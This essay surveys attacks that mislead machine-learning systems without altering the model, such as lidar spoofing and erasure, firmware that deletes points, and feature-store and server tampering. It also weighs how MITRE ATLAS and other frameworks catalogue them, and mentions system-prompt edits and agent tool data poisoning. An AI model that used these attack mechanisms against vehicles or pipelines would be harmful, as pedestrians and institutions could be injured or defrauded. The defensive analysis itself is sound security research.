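# Sensor, Network and Platform Attacks That Mislead Machine-Learning Systems Without Altering the Model

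## How an attack can mislead a learned component without altering it

Machine-learning systems act on data that other equipment measures, transmits and stores. An attacker who falsifies that data, or takes over the computers that run the system, can cause harm without changing the model. Such attacks include laser pulses fired at a vehicle's sensors, counterfeit satellite-navigation signals, edits to the records behind a bank's fraud score, and break-ins to the servers that run models. In a model-directed attack, by contrast, the attacker designs the attack around the model, by computing an input to fool it, poisoning its training data, or altering its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour).

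An automated yard truck shows the difference. Yard trucks move trailers between parking spaces and loading docks at warehouses. Vision Systems Design's *AI-Based Machine Vision Boosting Distribution Yard Efficiency* describes driverless electric yard trucks that carry cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing the return of its own laser pulses and produces a cloud of 3D points. According to FreightWaves' *Outrider builds industry-first safety system for driverless yard operations*, Outrider's trucks work alongside human drivers and pedestrians. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reported driverless operations with selected customers that year and orders for 2026 and 2027.

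Suppose the pedestrian detector on one such truck has passed all its developers' tests. As a warehouse worker crosses the truck's lane, someone by the fence fires laser pulses at the lidar, and the points that the worker's body should produce disappear from the point cloud. The detector processes the remaining points correctly and reports no pedestrian, because none of those points come from the worker.

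The truck example is invented, but researchers have demonstrated this kind of erasure. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) exploited the way lidar systems filter out very near echoes to make a commercial lidar drop the points of a real pedestrian before any detection software received them. Their equipment worked at up to 10 metres outdoors, on one model of lidar, and the only moving car they attacked was travelling at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone. These limits matter more on a motorway than in a yard. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), a paper on a hardened sensor chip, describes most commercial lidars as still vulnerable to spoofing that can erase pedestrians.

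The pedestrian detector is a learned component, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data. The truck is moving towards a worker it has not detected. Safety engineers would call this a hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. The worker may still step back in time and avoid injury. Mud on the lidar's window or a badly trained detector could also create this hazard without an attack.

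Security analysts tend to start instead with a threat catalogue, a published list of attack techniques that they use as prompts. The American non-profit MITRE maintains two well-known ones, ATLAS for AI and ATT&CK for computer systems in general. An analyst who knows that the truck contains a neural network may well open ATLAS and look for ways to attack that network, even though the person at the fence is attacking a sensor.

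### From the yard to the brakes

Between the worker in the lane and the truck's brakes lies a chain of equipment, and each link gives an attacker something to falsify.

Sensing starts when a laser pulse bounces off the worker's jacket and returns to the lidar. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues explain in *SoK* (2025; short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of structured survey) that in a typical sensor, a transducer turns the physical stimulus into an electrical signal, which circuits then amplify, filter and digitise. A sensor attack interferes with the signal or the sensor's hardware. Spoofing supplies a false signal that the receiver accepts as real, while jamming drowns out the real signal so that the receiver gets nothing usable.

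A sensor also runs its own software. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) planted dormant code in a lidar's firmware that deletes or adds points just before the sensor publishes its data. The manufacturer's engineers helped them in a closed test environment, so the work is good evidence of what such code could do but doesn't show that anyone has secretly put it into a product.

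A cable then carries the points to the truck's computer in packets. Someone with access to the vehicle's network could alter, drop or replay them. Cryptographic authentication of the link makes these attacks much harder, but it does not protect against data that was already false when the lidar sent it.

The next stage is preprocessing. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes how it works in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Software converts the LiDAR points into absolute coordinates, uses a stored map to discard those off the road, and sorts the remaining points within 60 metres into a 512-by-512 grid. For each cell it computes eight numbers, such as the count of points and the height of the tallest, and the neural network receives only those numbers. A false vehicle position could therefore corrupt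 the network's input even if every point were genuine, because the software would lay the map over the wrong ground.

The map is an example of stored context, information the system holds in advance and combines with fresh measurements. If an attacker redrew it so that the worker's crossing lay outside the drivable area, a filter like Apollo's would discard the points of anyone who walked there. Outside vehicles, stored context often sits in a feature store, a database that holds precomputed model inputs and supplies them during training and live use. IBM's *What is a feature store?* gives the example of fraud detection, where the inputs might include a customer's number of transactions in the past week. An attacker who can write a false count into the data pipeline, the software that collects, transforms and delivers such values, can change the fraud score.

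The model runs on serving infrastructure, meaning the servers, software and settings that execute a trained model and return its outputs. On the truck this is an onboard computer, while at a bank it is more likely a machine in a data centre. An intruder who controls this infrastructure could leave the weights unchanged and either give the model a different input or bypass it and return an answer of his own.

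Even when the network's output is correct, other software must process it before the truck can act on it. Apollo's software keeps only the cells whose probability of belonging to an obstacle exceeds 0.5, groups them, drops the groups with low average confidence, draws a box around each remaining group and tracks the boxes from one frame to the next. The thresholds are ordinary settings, and someone who raised them far enough would hide pedestrians from the truck even though the lidar and the network were both working correctly.

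Most vehicles also use sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of objects or position. TNO's *Automated vehicle technology for yards* describes the Dutch research institute's work on fusing onboard sensors so that yard vehicles can locate themselves accurately. Fusion is the best hope for the worker in the lane, since the truck's cameras and radar still register a person. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK*, another survey of the same type, that a false lidar reading affects later stages only if it dominates the combined estimate. They warn that an attack that succeeds against one component may not harm the system. Only an end-to-end test, which follows the attack from the falsified signal to the behaviour of the whole vehicle, can show whether it does.

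At the end of the chain, software predicts where the surrounding objects will go, plans a path, and commands the steering and brakes. An attacker could forge those commands, but Hallyburton and Pajic point out that steering and braking are the most hardened and closely monitored parts of a vehicle, with authenticated control networks and their own functional-safety standard, while the sensors that feed them get far less scrutiny. An attacker who can make the planner keep driving does not need to forge brake commands.

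### Would the attack survive a change of model?

An attack belongs to this class, rather than to attacks directed at the model, if it would still work after the model was replaced with another that does the same job from the same inputs. The inputs must stay the same because a detector that used only cameras would be unaffected by any lidar attack, so switching to one would not show which class the attack belongs to. The test classifies attacks by how they work and does not measure how dangerous they are.

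A blinding laser is a clear example of an attack that can mislead a learned component without altering it. Strong light saturates an optical sensor, which then gives its maximum output regardless of the scene, and no model can recover the scene from that output.

Erasing a pedestrian from lidar data can mislead different perception systems without the attacker knowing their models in detail. Cao and colleagues (2022) assumed an attacker who knew the model of lidar and roughly which driving software filtered its data, but nothing about the detector's parameters or outputs. They simulated the erasure on recorded street scenes, using 100 pedestrians whom Apollo had detected with high confidence, and tested three perception systems. The pedestrian's score fell below the reporting threshold once the attack covered 3 degrees of the lidar's view in Apollo and 2 degrees in PointPillars. In Autoware,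 which groups points into clusters, the pedestrian's whole cluster disappeared at 8 degrees. Hallyburton and Pajic call their firmware attack "model-agnostic" because it corrupts the data before any model receives it. Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) rely on this property to compare perception models in their benchmark *ATLAS* (unrelated to MITRE's catalogue of the same name). They simulate the addition and removal of lidar points in real driving sequences, with no access to the model under test.

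An optimised sticker on a road sign usually depends on the model it targets. The attacker computes its pattern against one particular model, or against a public stand-in for the real target, and the camera accurately captures the sign with the sticker on it. Xiao and colleagues leave such stickers out of their survey of sensor weaknesses because they exploit none. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when the model changes. They used published methods and publicly available models to build stickers meant to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs, then tested them on four commercial vehicle models. Of 30 combinations of sign, method, stand-in model and vehicle, 28 had no effect. The success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the papers that had proposed the attacks.

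Commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has dealt with it, so a sticker that hides a sign has to work at every moment when the camera might detect the sign. Changing the vehicle therefore changed both the model and the memory around it, and the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. An attack also worked every time against certain functions, so the evidence supports an answer no stronger than "usually no".

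Spoofing a lidar with points optimised against one detector exploits both the sensor and that particular network. In 2019 Cao and colleagues first tried plain spoofing on Apollo. They injected false points in various shapes and at various angles, including a fake wall, but the detector never registered an obstacle. Their laser covered only about 8 degrees, too little to imitate a whole object close to the car. They then assumed full access to the network and searched for arrangements of points that it would misread. Optimisation alone succeeded 30% of the time on average, and combining it with broad sampling raised this to about 75%. The laser equipment would work on any detector that uses the lidar, but the points were optimised against one network, and the result doesn't show that they would mislead another.

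A year later, *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) presented a spoofing attack that needed no access to the model and deceived all three detectors it targeted. A real car appears as a handful of points only when it is far away or partly hidden. The detectors did not check for these conditions, so they accepted a sparse imitation of a half-hidden car placed in the open as genuine. The attack still depends on a weakness of learned models, but one that several of them share. The answer to the replacement test is yes for those three detectors, but unknown for a fourth that does check. For attacks like these, it is more useful to apply the test separately to the means of injection and the injected pattern than to the attack as a whole.

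### What a learned component changes

Lasers and doctored databases can mislead a system that contains no machine learning. A car with a hand-written rule to brake for any cluster of lidar points would also fail to brake if an attack removed the cluster. The learned component matters mainly for what happens after the false input arrives.

A learned component usually returns an answer, even when its input is not credible. Apollo's network produces values for every cell of its grid, more than 260,000 in all, whether a cell holds a person, a bush or nothing. The values include the probability of an obstacle, its likely class and height, and a confidence score for the detection, but none indicates that the input is not credible. An engineer who writes a rule by hand can also specify which inputs are out of bounds, but nobody has a full list of the inputs on which a trained network behaves well,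 because that range is implicit in the training data.

Confidence scores may not reveal the attack to the planner. When all of the worker's points are gone, there is no detection to score. When some remain, the score falls, as it did in the 2022 simulations, but the software discards detections below its threshold. The planner then receives a shorter list of objects, with no indication that one was dropped.

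A detector can give a false object as high a confidence score as a real person. Hallyburton and Pajic injected a person-shaped cluster of points into two recordings and ran a 3D detector over them. The detector reported a person in 77% of the frames in the longer recording. Its mean confidence scores for the false person in the two recordings were 0.35 and 0.37, compared with a median of 0.21 for real people in the same recordings. Hallyburton and Pajic adapted the detector themselves and present this as a limited check, so the results show that confidence scores can fail to flag a false object, but not how often this happens.

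The errors can also look like normal operation. The same researchers tested their altered lidar on a military-style autonomous vehicle with unmodified commercial-grade driving software and working cameras. When the planted code made the lidar stop publishing data, the vehicle made an emergency stop, as it would for an ordinary fault. When the code deleted only the points of a traffic barrel ahead, the packets kept their usual format and timing, and the vehicle drove into the barrel. Each test was a single demonstration. The researchers guess that the cameras did not help because the software gave the lidar most of the weight for nearby obstacles, but they did not inspect how it combined its sensor data.

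A yard truck could have the same gap. According to FreightWaves, Outrider claims that its trucks have redundant hazard detection and real-time health monitoring that can override unsafe behaviour and stop the vehicle. This monitoring would presumably halt the truck if its lidar stopped sending data. But if the lidar wrongly reported an empty lane, the monitoring would have nothing to react to unless a camera or radar on the same truck detected the worker and the software acted on that detection.

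## Four views of where these attacks belong and how much they matter

Several groups could be responsible for dealing with a laser aimed at a yard truck. The warehouse's security staff guard the fence and the network, the detector's developers test the model, and safety engineers work out how the truck might injure someone. Specialists disagree about whose problem it is. Some regard it as ordinary security, which existing threat catalogues cover well enough when analysts use several together. Others want the AI catalogues to list such attacks, because the harm depends on how a learned component reacts. A group of safety engineers thinks no list of attacks is enough and starts from the losses it wants to prevent. Sceptics say researchers overstate the danger.

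### Ordinary security problems

An intruder usually gets into a system through a weakness such as a stolen password or an unpatched server, whether or not the system runs a neural network. Security teams already know how to deal with these weaknesses. If they treated every system that contains a model as a new kind of problem, they would duplicate much of their existing work and might neglect the parts that attackers reach first.

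MITRE's own account of its catalogues fits this view. In a fact sheet, MITRE (2023) says it modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK and calls the techniques in the two "complementary". *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) says that traditional cybersecurity models remain essential but do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. An analyst would therefore look up the break-in in ATT&CK and the poisoned training data in ATLAS.

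*AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes an intruder who might enter through an office network, move through a server at the edge of the mobile network, blind a learned attack detector and finally disrupt an industrial process. ATT&CK's enterprise section covers the entry, ATLAS covers the blinding, and ATT&CK's section on industrial control systems covers the physical disruption. The paper combines all three because "no individual matrix covers this full chain".

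*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) gives similar advice to red teams, which test a system by playing the attacker. It recommends taking the AI-specific steps of an exercise from ATLAS and the surrounding steps, such as the abuse of stolen credentials, from ATT&CK. According to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a companion report to ATLAS called SAFE-AI links the threats in ATLAS to the controls in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard list of security measures. An organisation that already applies those controls could therefore build on them to protect its AI systems.

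*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) applies the combined approach to sensors, in a threat model for robots that take instructions through a language model. It labels GPS spoofing and camera blinding with ATT&CK codes but false lidar points with an ATLAS code, although all three attacks interfere with a physical signal before the robot's software receives it. The two catalogues together had a code for each attack, but an analyst who has already thought of an attack can usually find a label for it. A catalogue is more useful if it helps analysts find attacks they had not considered.

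Cunningham and Dotter report that a project with industry partners added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to MITRE's ATLAS, which now has monthly releases. MITRE does not claim that the existing entries are enough. The belief that analysts can manage with the current catalogues is a common working assumption with no clear author.

### A place in the AI catalogues

The argument for listing these attacks in AI catalogues is that developers need to consider how false data affects their models. A network specialist who learns that a lidar has lost some points may record a sensor fault and move on. The detector's developers are better placed to know how many lidar points on a pedestrian can go missing before the detector reports an empty lane. But nothing prompts them to check if they consult only an AI catalogue that describes only attacks on models.

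Cisco has acted on this reasoning in the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), which presents a taxonomy of AI threats with a separate heading for cyber-physical and sensor attacks, including an entry for sensor spoofing. Cisco criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks rather than forward-looking scenarios, and for gaps in areas such as multimodal attacks. Cisco sells security products and is promoting its own framework, so it has a commercial interest in criticising a rival catalogue.

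Researchers who study embodied AI (AI that controls a robot or another physical body) also tend to treat sensor attacks as part of their subject. The survey *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (2025) has a section on sensor spoofing, including attacks on touch sensors, and lists collisions and failed navigation among the consequences. *From bits to atoms* (2026) groups optimised patches with projected light and with sound that disturbs a camera. Of these, only the patches usually depend on a particular model, but an engineer protecting the camera needs to consider all three.

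These works organise the subject in their own way and do not amount to a proposal to amend ATLAS. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) names attacks missing from ATLAS, but none of its examples falsifies a sensor's reading. They are two ways of inferring private information, as well as prompt stealing, adversarial fine-tuning and Rowhammer, a hardware attack that corrupts a computer's memory. Outsiders could propose sensor attacks through the new submission procedures that Cunningham and Dotter describe. Laboratory work might qualify, because MITRE accepts realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups as well as attacks observed in the real world.

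### "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"

The best-known argument for looking beyond the model is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and companies such as Meta and Norton. A gradient shows how small changes to an input would change a model's output, so an attacker who can compute it can efficiently find inputs that fool the model. The paper argues that researchers concentrate on such attackers, while real ones use easier methods against the system as a whole.

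The model may be only a small part of a system, as in Facebook's defences against spam, which have four layers. Three check whether an action comes from a script, whether the account or permission behind it is legitimate, and whether the account behaves like a normal user's. The final layer examines the content, and the deep-learning classifiers that researchers usually attack are most useful there. A blocked spammer typically cannot tell which layer caught him, so he cannot keep querying the classifier and adjusting the post until it passes, which many research papers assume attackers can do.

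Apruzzese and colleagues studied what real attackers do by examining a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate genuine websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and sent them to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these and picked out the first 100 that looked like possible adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as blurring the company's logo (23 pages), cropping images (20) and leaving out the company's name (16).

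The researchers concluded that these tricks probably did not come from gradient computations, but acknowledged that they could not be certain. Their sample also provides limited support for the title's claim, because it contained only pages about which the detector was unsure. A page optimised well enough to pass with high confidence would not have appeared in it. In a conference poster with the same title, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, and call for better forensic methods to find out whether they do.

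Their review of research is better supported. They analysed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% used image data, only 20% experimented on real machine-learning systems, and 27% did not mention costs at all. They recommend that researchers specify what an attacker knows and can do at every component of a system, including the preprocessing, and weigh the costs to both attacker and defender. An attack is likely if it brings a large benefit at a low cost, and a defender should pay for a countermeasure only if the likelihood and the damage together justify it.

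Apruzzese and colleagues welcome studies in which the attacker tampers with hardware or source code instead of targeting the model. They also discuss an experiment in which researchers showed self-driving cars a flat "phantom" of a person. The cars stopped, as their developers intended them to for a human silhouette, so the attack succeeded without a model error.

This argument concerns the threat models in research papers, so it supports a wider scope for AI catalogues only by extension. Its evidence about attackers comes from spam, phishing and similar online abuse, where another attempt costs almost nothing, whereas someone who wants to blind a truck's sensors needs equipment and must be nearby. The reasoning about cost could even suggest that laser attacks matter less, because a vandal may find it easier to smear mud on the lidar's window.

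*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites the paper when noting the lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade network intrusion detection. It adds that outsiders normally can't access a deployed detector's gradients. But *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker without gradients could run a similar search by making random changes and keeping the best result. The absence of gradients doesn't rule out attackers optimising against a model.

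### Starting from the losses

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, start from the losses a system must prevent, whereas both positions on catalogues assume that a good enough list of attacks will lead analysts to the danger. Young and Leveson's method, STPA-Sec, extends a technique for analysing accidents to deliberate attacks. A team of security, operations and domain experts works down from the losses to the vulnerable states that could lead to them, then looks for ways to keep the system out of those states. Young and Leveson want analysts to examine the structure that let the system become vulnerable instead of treating the threat as the cause of the loss.

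The argument for this approach is that defenders can identify the losses they must prevent and decide how their own system is built, but can only guess who might attack and how. The list of unacceptable losses is also shorter than the list of possible attacks, which grows as attackers invent new methods. For the yard truck, the loss is an injured worker. A laser, altered firmware, a redrawn map and a dirty lidar window can all produce the same hazard, an undetected worker in the truck's path. Requiring the truck to slow down whenever its sensors disagree about the lane ahead could help in each case without anyone having to predict the cause, provided that another sensor still detects the worker.

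Fleming, in *Introduction to STPA‐Sec*, adds a historical reason to doubt the usual methods. Cybersecurity developed around pure software systems, not systems that interact with the physical world and can change it. Methods designed to protect files and accounts may therefore be poorly suited to a moving truck. *SAFE and Secure* describes a similar hazard analysis, in which analysts separate an error's immediate effect on a component from its cause. This lets them handle accidents and attacks together.

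The catalogues also lack the ranking by impact that a loss-based analysis supplies. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on scoring AI risks, reports that Hamon and colleagues criticise ATLAS for this, though they say it classifies threats well. An analyst could not tell from an entry for sensor spoofing whether the result would be a brief stop or a crushed worker, because that depends on the particular truck and yard.

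Starting from losses has weaknesses too. No analysis can prove that it has found every route to a hazard, and a team that has never heard of lidar erasure may assume that a lidar either works or visibly fails. The method may also suit some systems better than others. *data flow based extension of the system theoretic process analysis* reports limitations in STPA-Sec for systems organised around flows of data and proposes an extension. A bank's fraud-scoring pipeline is such a system. The original technique was designed for systems more like a truck with a controller, brakes and sensors.

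### An overstated danger

Sceptics argue that laboratory attacks seldom work against a complete system with several sensors, tracking software and safety limits. They also argue that people who break into model servers mostly want computing power or data and have little interest in changing a model's answers. This combined view is common in practice but can't be clearly attributed to any one author, and the researchers who come closest to it make narrower arguments.

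Zhang and colleagues offer the best support for the view that the danger of sensor attacks is overstated. They warn that a successful attack on one component may not harm the vehicle. But they do not call the danger overstated themselves, and their survey also identifies 12 attack routes that earlier work had overlooked. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* also offers mixed support. Its survey of 271 industrial practitioners compared the six most studied attacks on AI with how companies use AI. Research was "often too generous with the attacker", assuming access to information that real attackers rarely have, but all six threat models did apply to some systems in practice.

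Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make the most explicit economic case. They ask when a company should pay for a robust model, one trained to resist adversarial inputs. Such models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs and can cost over 100 times as much computation to train. The calculation compares the expected cost of errors. Suppose that a normal model has accuracy A, that a fraction p of its inputs are attacks, and that every attack on it succeeds. A robust model loses z in accuracy but makes no more errors on attacks than on other inputs. Leaving training costs aside, if an error costs the same whether or not an attacker caused it, the two models break even when

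z = A × p.

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is above 94.05%, a loss of less than 0.95 percentage points. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build one.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs. Let c be the cost of an error caused by an attack, as a multiple of the cost of an ordinary error. The break-even loss then becomes

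z = A × p × c / (1 − p + p × c).

If c is 100 and the other numbers stay the same, a company could accept a loss of almost 48 percentage points. Raff and colleagues recognise that costs can differ this much, and give the example of a fraudulent loan. The attacker may move the money beyond the reach of the courts, while an ordinary borrower might repay.

Their argument also covers robust models, which would not restore a pedestrian's erased lidar points. They recommend looking for protection elsewhere in the system, which for a truck could well mean a better sensor or a second one. A company that took their advice could spend more on sensor security.

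The claim about intruders rests on a plausible account of their motives. A thief can sell stolen data or use a server's processors to mine cryptocurrency without knowing what the models on it do. To make money from a changed prediction, he has to understand the application and find a way to exploit the error. This reasoning applies best to criminals who attack many companies at once, and less well to someone with a grudge against one warehouse or a borrower who needs one bank to approve a loan.

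### Which of these views can go together

Separating the question of where an attack belongs from the question of how much it matters removes much of the disagreement. A sceptic can agree that ATLAS should list sensor spoofing and still give it a low priority. Cunningham and Dotter describe a new ATLAS filter that lets users distinguish emerging threats from mature ones, so adding an attack need not mean that it is common.

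Analysts can also use catalogues within a loss-based analysis. Young and Leveson present STPA-Sec as an addition to traditional security methods. A team could identify the hazard first, then consult ATT&CK and ATLAS for ways an attacker might cause it. This would address the main weakness of each approach, since the analysis connects an attack to its harm and the catalogues list causes the team might miss.

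The views still conflict when someone claims that one approach is sufficient. If the current catalogues already lead analysts to sensor and pipeline attacks, new entries would add little. A longer ATLAS will not solve the problem either if no list can reliably lead analysts to these attacks. A company with a fixed budget also has to answer the sceptics' question, because money it spends on hardening a lidar is not available for patching servers.

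### What evidence would decide between them

Reading the catalogues can partly settle whether they cover these attacks. An entry fully covers an attack if it describes the mechanism clearly enough for an analyst who has never heard of the attack to recognise that his system is exposed. A broad entry that he could connect to the attack only after learning about it counts for much less. A more demanding test would be to have two groups of analysts examine the same system, one using the existing catalogues and the other using catalogues with added entries, and compare what they find.

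Showing that a sensor attack is feasible requires physical experiments on current commercial products. The strongest results would come from tests with realistic distances, moving targets and attackers who have no inside help. Deleting lidar points in software can show how a detector would respond, but not whether a laser could delete those points. Failed attacks are also evidence if the researchers had suitable equipment and made a serious attempt.

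Researchers need end-to-end tests to learn whether an attack still works against the whole system. A pedestrian missed in one frame of lidar data is weak evidence that a truck will fail to brake if it tracks objects over many frames and also has cameras. Repeated failures to brake in end-to-end tests would support those who want more attention paid to these attacks, while consistently normal braking would support the sceptics, at least for that vehicle and attack.

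Incident reports and forensic records can show what intruders do with access to model servers, but they are likely to miss some attacks. Cryptocurrency mining shows up as heavy processor use, while an altered prediction may look like one of the model's ordinary mistakes. A long record of mining and theft would therefore support the sceptics only if the victims could also have noticed tampering, and many may have been unable to. In the robot system that *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* analyses, none of the main components keeps signed, tamper-resistant logs of the commands or sensor data it processes, so investigators could not reliably trace an unsafe movement to its source.

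Choosing a method also requires a comparison. Separate teams could analyse the same system, some starting from catalogues and some from losses, without knowing which hazards the organisers expect them to find. The organisers would count the real hazards each team found, the false alarms it raised and the hours it took. A worked example by a method's inventors can show that the method is usable, but it is weak evidence that other analysts would find the same hazard, because the inventors usually know the hazard in advance.

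## Whether the threat catalogues and safety standards cover these attacks

Anyone can check whether the catalogues miss these attacks by looking them up, and eight make a reasonable sample. Three interfere with what a sensor receives: lidar erasure, camera blinding and GPS spoofing. In a fourth, virtual-camera injection, a fraudster's software passes a prepared video to an app as though it came from the phone's camera. Two others change data after it is collected, one in transit and one in a feature store. The last two are a takeover of the server that runs a model, and edits to a system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before a user's message.

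Each attack gets one of four grades. It is "named" if an entry would alert an analyst who had never heard of the attack. It has "only a general entry" if the analyst would already need to know about the attack to connect it to the entry. It is "covered without the effect on a model" if an entry describes a break-in or a change to data but not what happens to a model's output. It is "absent" if there is no relevant entry.

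### Sensor attacks in ATLAS

MITRE publishes ATLAS as a data file of tactics (an attacker's aims, such as getting into a system), techniques (ways of achieving them), mitigations and case studies. In the July 2026 version, the technique closest to a sensor attack is Physical Environment Access, which dates from 2021. MITRE writes that an attacker can "influence the model through access to wherever the data is being collected", and that changing data during collection lets the attacker adapt attacks designed for digital access.

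This is broad enough to include a laser aimed at a lidar, but the entry doesn't mention any type of sensor or physical signal. Its remark about digital attacks suggests a sticker that someone optimises on a computer and then prints. A related technique, Verify Attack, suggests the same kind of attack, because it describes an attacker who tests an attack digitally before using it in the physical environment, whereas lidar erasure needs no such test against the model.

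ATLAS lists laser pointers and light bulbs under Physical Countermeasures as tools for disrupting or degrading sensors. That is enough to warn a camera's owner, so camera blinding counts as named in ATLAS. But MITRE files the entry under Acquire Infrastructure, alongside rented cloud servers and web domains, so it describes obtaining the tools. For using them, an analyst has to look under Physical Environment Access.

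The platform labels make Physical Countermeasures, the technique that mentions laser pointers, harder to find. It is labelled only "Enterprise", while Physical Environment Access is labelled for predictive, generative and agentic AI. Someone protecting a pedestrian detector who filtered for predictive AI techniques would miss Physical Countermeasures.

MITRE mentions lidar and radar in a mitigation, Predictive AI Multi-Sensor Fusion, where it recommends using independent sensors, ideally of several types, in case an attacker manipulates, obstructs or disrupts one. A reader could infer from this advice that an attacker could target a lidar, but would probably imagine only a lidar that visibly fails.

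MITRE also mentions a "sensor platform" under the tactic Initial Access, as an example of a device that an attacker might break into. This covers the altered lidar firmware that Hallyburton and Pajic tested, because a modern lidar is a small computer, but it doesn't cover the person at the fence, who never breaks into anything. The technique for compromised hardware in the supply chain could also include altered firmware, but its examples are the processors that run models.

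Each technique also has a maturity label. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines the lowest, Feasible, as shown to work in a research or academic setting. The next, Demonstrated, is for techniques that have worked against realistic systems, and the highest, Realized, is for those that real attackers have used. Physical Environment Access and Physical Countermeasures are both Demonstrated. The labels don't show how practical lidar erasure is, because each applies to a whole entry, and Physical Countermeasures includes T-shirts with adversarial patterns as well as lasers.

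The case studies sometimes supply details that the techniques leave out. PromptRiskDB, a third-party index, links Physical Countermeasures to a 2020 exercise in which MITRE's red team evaded a face identification system. That exercise used a camera but targeted the model behind it. Another case, closer to the attacks in the sample, involved a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority. MITRE reports losses of over $77 million from this attack in its 2023 fact sheet. ATLAS describes it as a camera hijack, in which fraudsters in China used modified phones to feed prepared videos into the identity check. The nearest technique, Generate Deepfakes, mentions fooling biometric checks but covers only how the false video is made, not how it gets into the app.

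MITRE has been expanding ATLAS quickly, but mostly to cover AI agents, stolen credentials and malicious software. The July 2026 file has 35 top-level techniques dated since the end of September 2025, and none describes interference with a physical sensor. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for contributing to the recent expansion. Five are banks and none is a vehicle manufacturer, which may partly explain the emphasis.

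Another AI threat catalogue, AATMF, has an entry on attacks against sensor fusion. It warns that fusion software usually treats disagreement between sensors as noise or a fault, and it recommends checking GPS positions against inertial navigation and visual localisation. But it cross-references the ATLAS entry on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text or media that a language model will read. A false GPS position contains no instructions, so that entry addresses a different problem.

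### Data, servers and system prompts in the AI catalogues

*What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) calls tampering with a vehicle sensor's raw data packets a "cyber-level" attack, as distinct from attacks through physical channels, such as spoofing. The ATLAS entry "Physical Environment Access" could cover such tampering because it mentions changing data during collection, but few people would look for altered packets under that title.

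Craft Adversarial Data is a better fit. MITRE defines adversarial data as model inputs modified to produce an effect the attacker wants, such as a misclassification or a missed detection. Taken literally, this definition covers a deleted lidar packet and a false transaction count in a bank's records. But all five sub-techniques are about what to change. Three use optimisation, one uses trial and error, and one adds a trigger for a backdoor planted earlier. None covers where in the system the attacker makes the change, which someone protecting a cable or a database needs to know.

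MITRE limits its Training Data Poisoning entry to data for training or fine-tuning, so the entry does not cover all feature-store tampering. A fraudster who changes his transaction count in the feature store just before applying for a loan does not change the trained model. His attack would fit the entry only if the bank later retrained its model on the false value.

ATLAS does have a technique, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, that describes almost the same attack on a different kind of system. The attacker changes data in a source the victim trusts, such as a database, so that an AI agent retrieves false information or hidden instructions. MITRE labels the technique for agentic AI only, so it would not direct an analyst to the same attack on a conventional fraud score. Extending it to databases that feed predictive models would cover much of what ATLAS now omits.

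The July 2026 ATLAS file includes tactics for command and control (communicating with compromised machines), which MITRE added in April 2024, and lateral movement (spreading from one compromised computer to others), which it added in October 2025. Claims in some commentary that ATLAS lacks these tactics are out of date. Under Lateral Movement, MITRE names model registries, vector databases and training pipelines as places an intruder might go next.

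The file describes the break-in itself well, including attacks on internet-facing software, reverse shells (connections that let an outsider control a machine) and escapes from a container to its host computer. One of the case studies is ShadowRay, a campaign against exposed servers running Ray, a framework for distributing AI workloads. Machine Compromise covers the reverse case, in which the attacker uses an AI component to take over the machine.

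An intruder who controls a model server could change the model's answers after it produces them, without altering the model. MITRE ATLAS comes close to describing this attack under its Impact tactic, which notes that business processes can look fine after an attacker has altered them. But its descriptions of the techniques for entering a server do not mention false predictions, so ATLAS covers the server takeover but not its effect on the model's answers.

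An altered system prompt gets the fullest treatment of the eight. Modify AI Agent Configuration describes an attacker who edits the system prompt in a configuration file, which affects every agent that shares the file. The results can include leaked data and weaker security controls. In July 2026 MITRE added Modify Prompt Construction Logic, which covers attacks on the instructions and templates packaged in the same file as a model's weights. According to the new entry, such an attack can manipulate outputs without changing the weights. ATLAS therefore already includes attacks that leave the weights intact, so that feature alone would not rule out an entry on lidar erasure.

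The US standards agency NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST AI 100-2. The 2025 edition classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. These capabilities include control over the data a model receives after deployment, and the taxonomy discusses physical attacks such as altered road signs. As in ATLAS, the wording could cover a falsified sensor reading, but most of the examples are inputs designed to fool a model.

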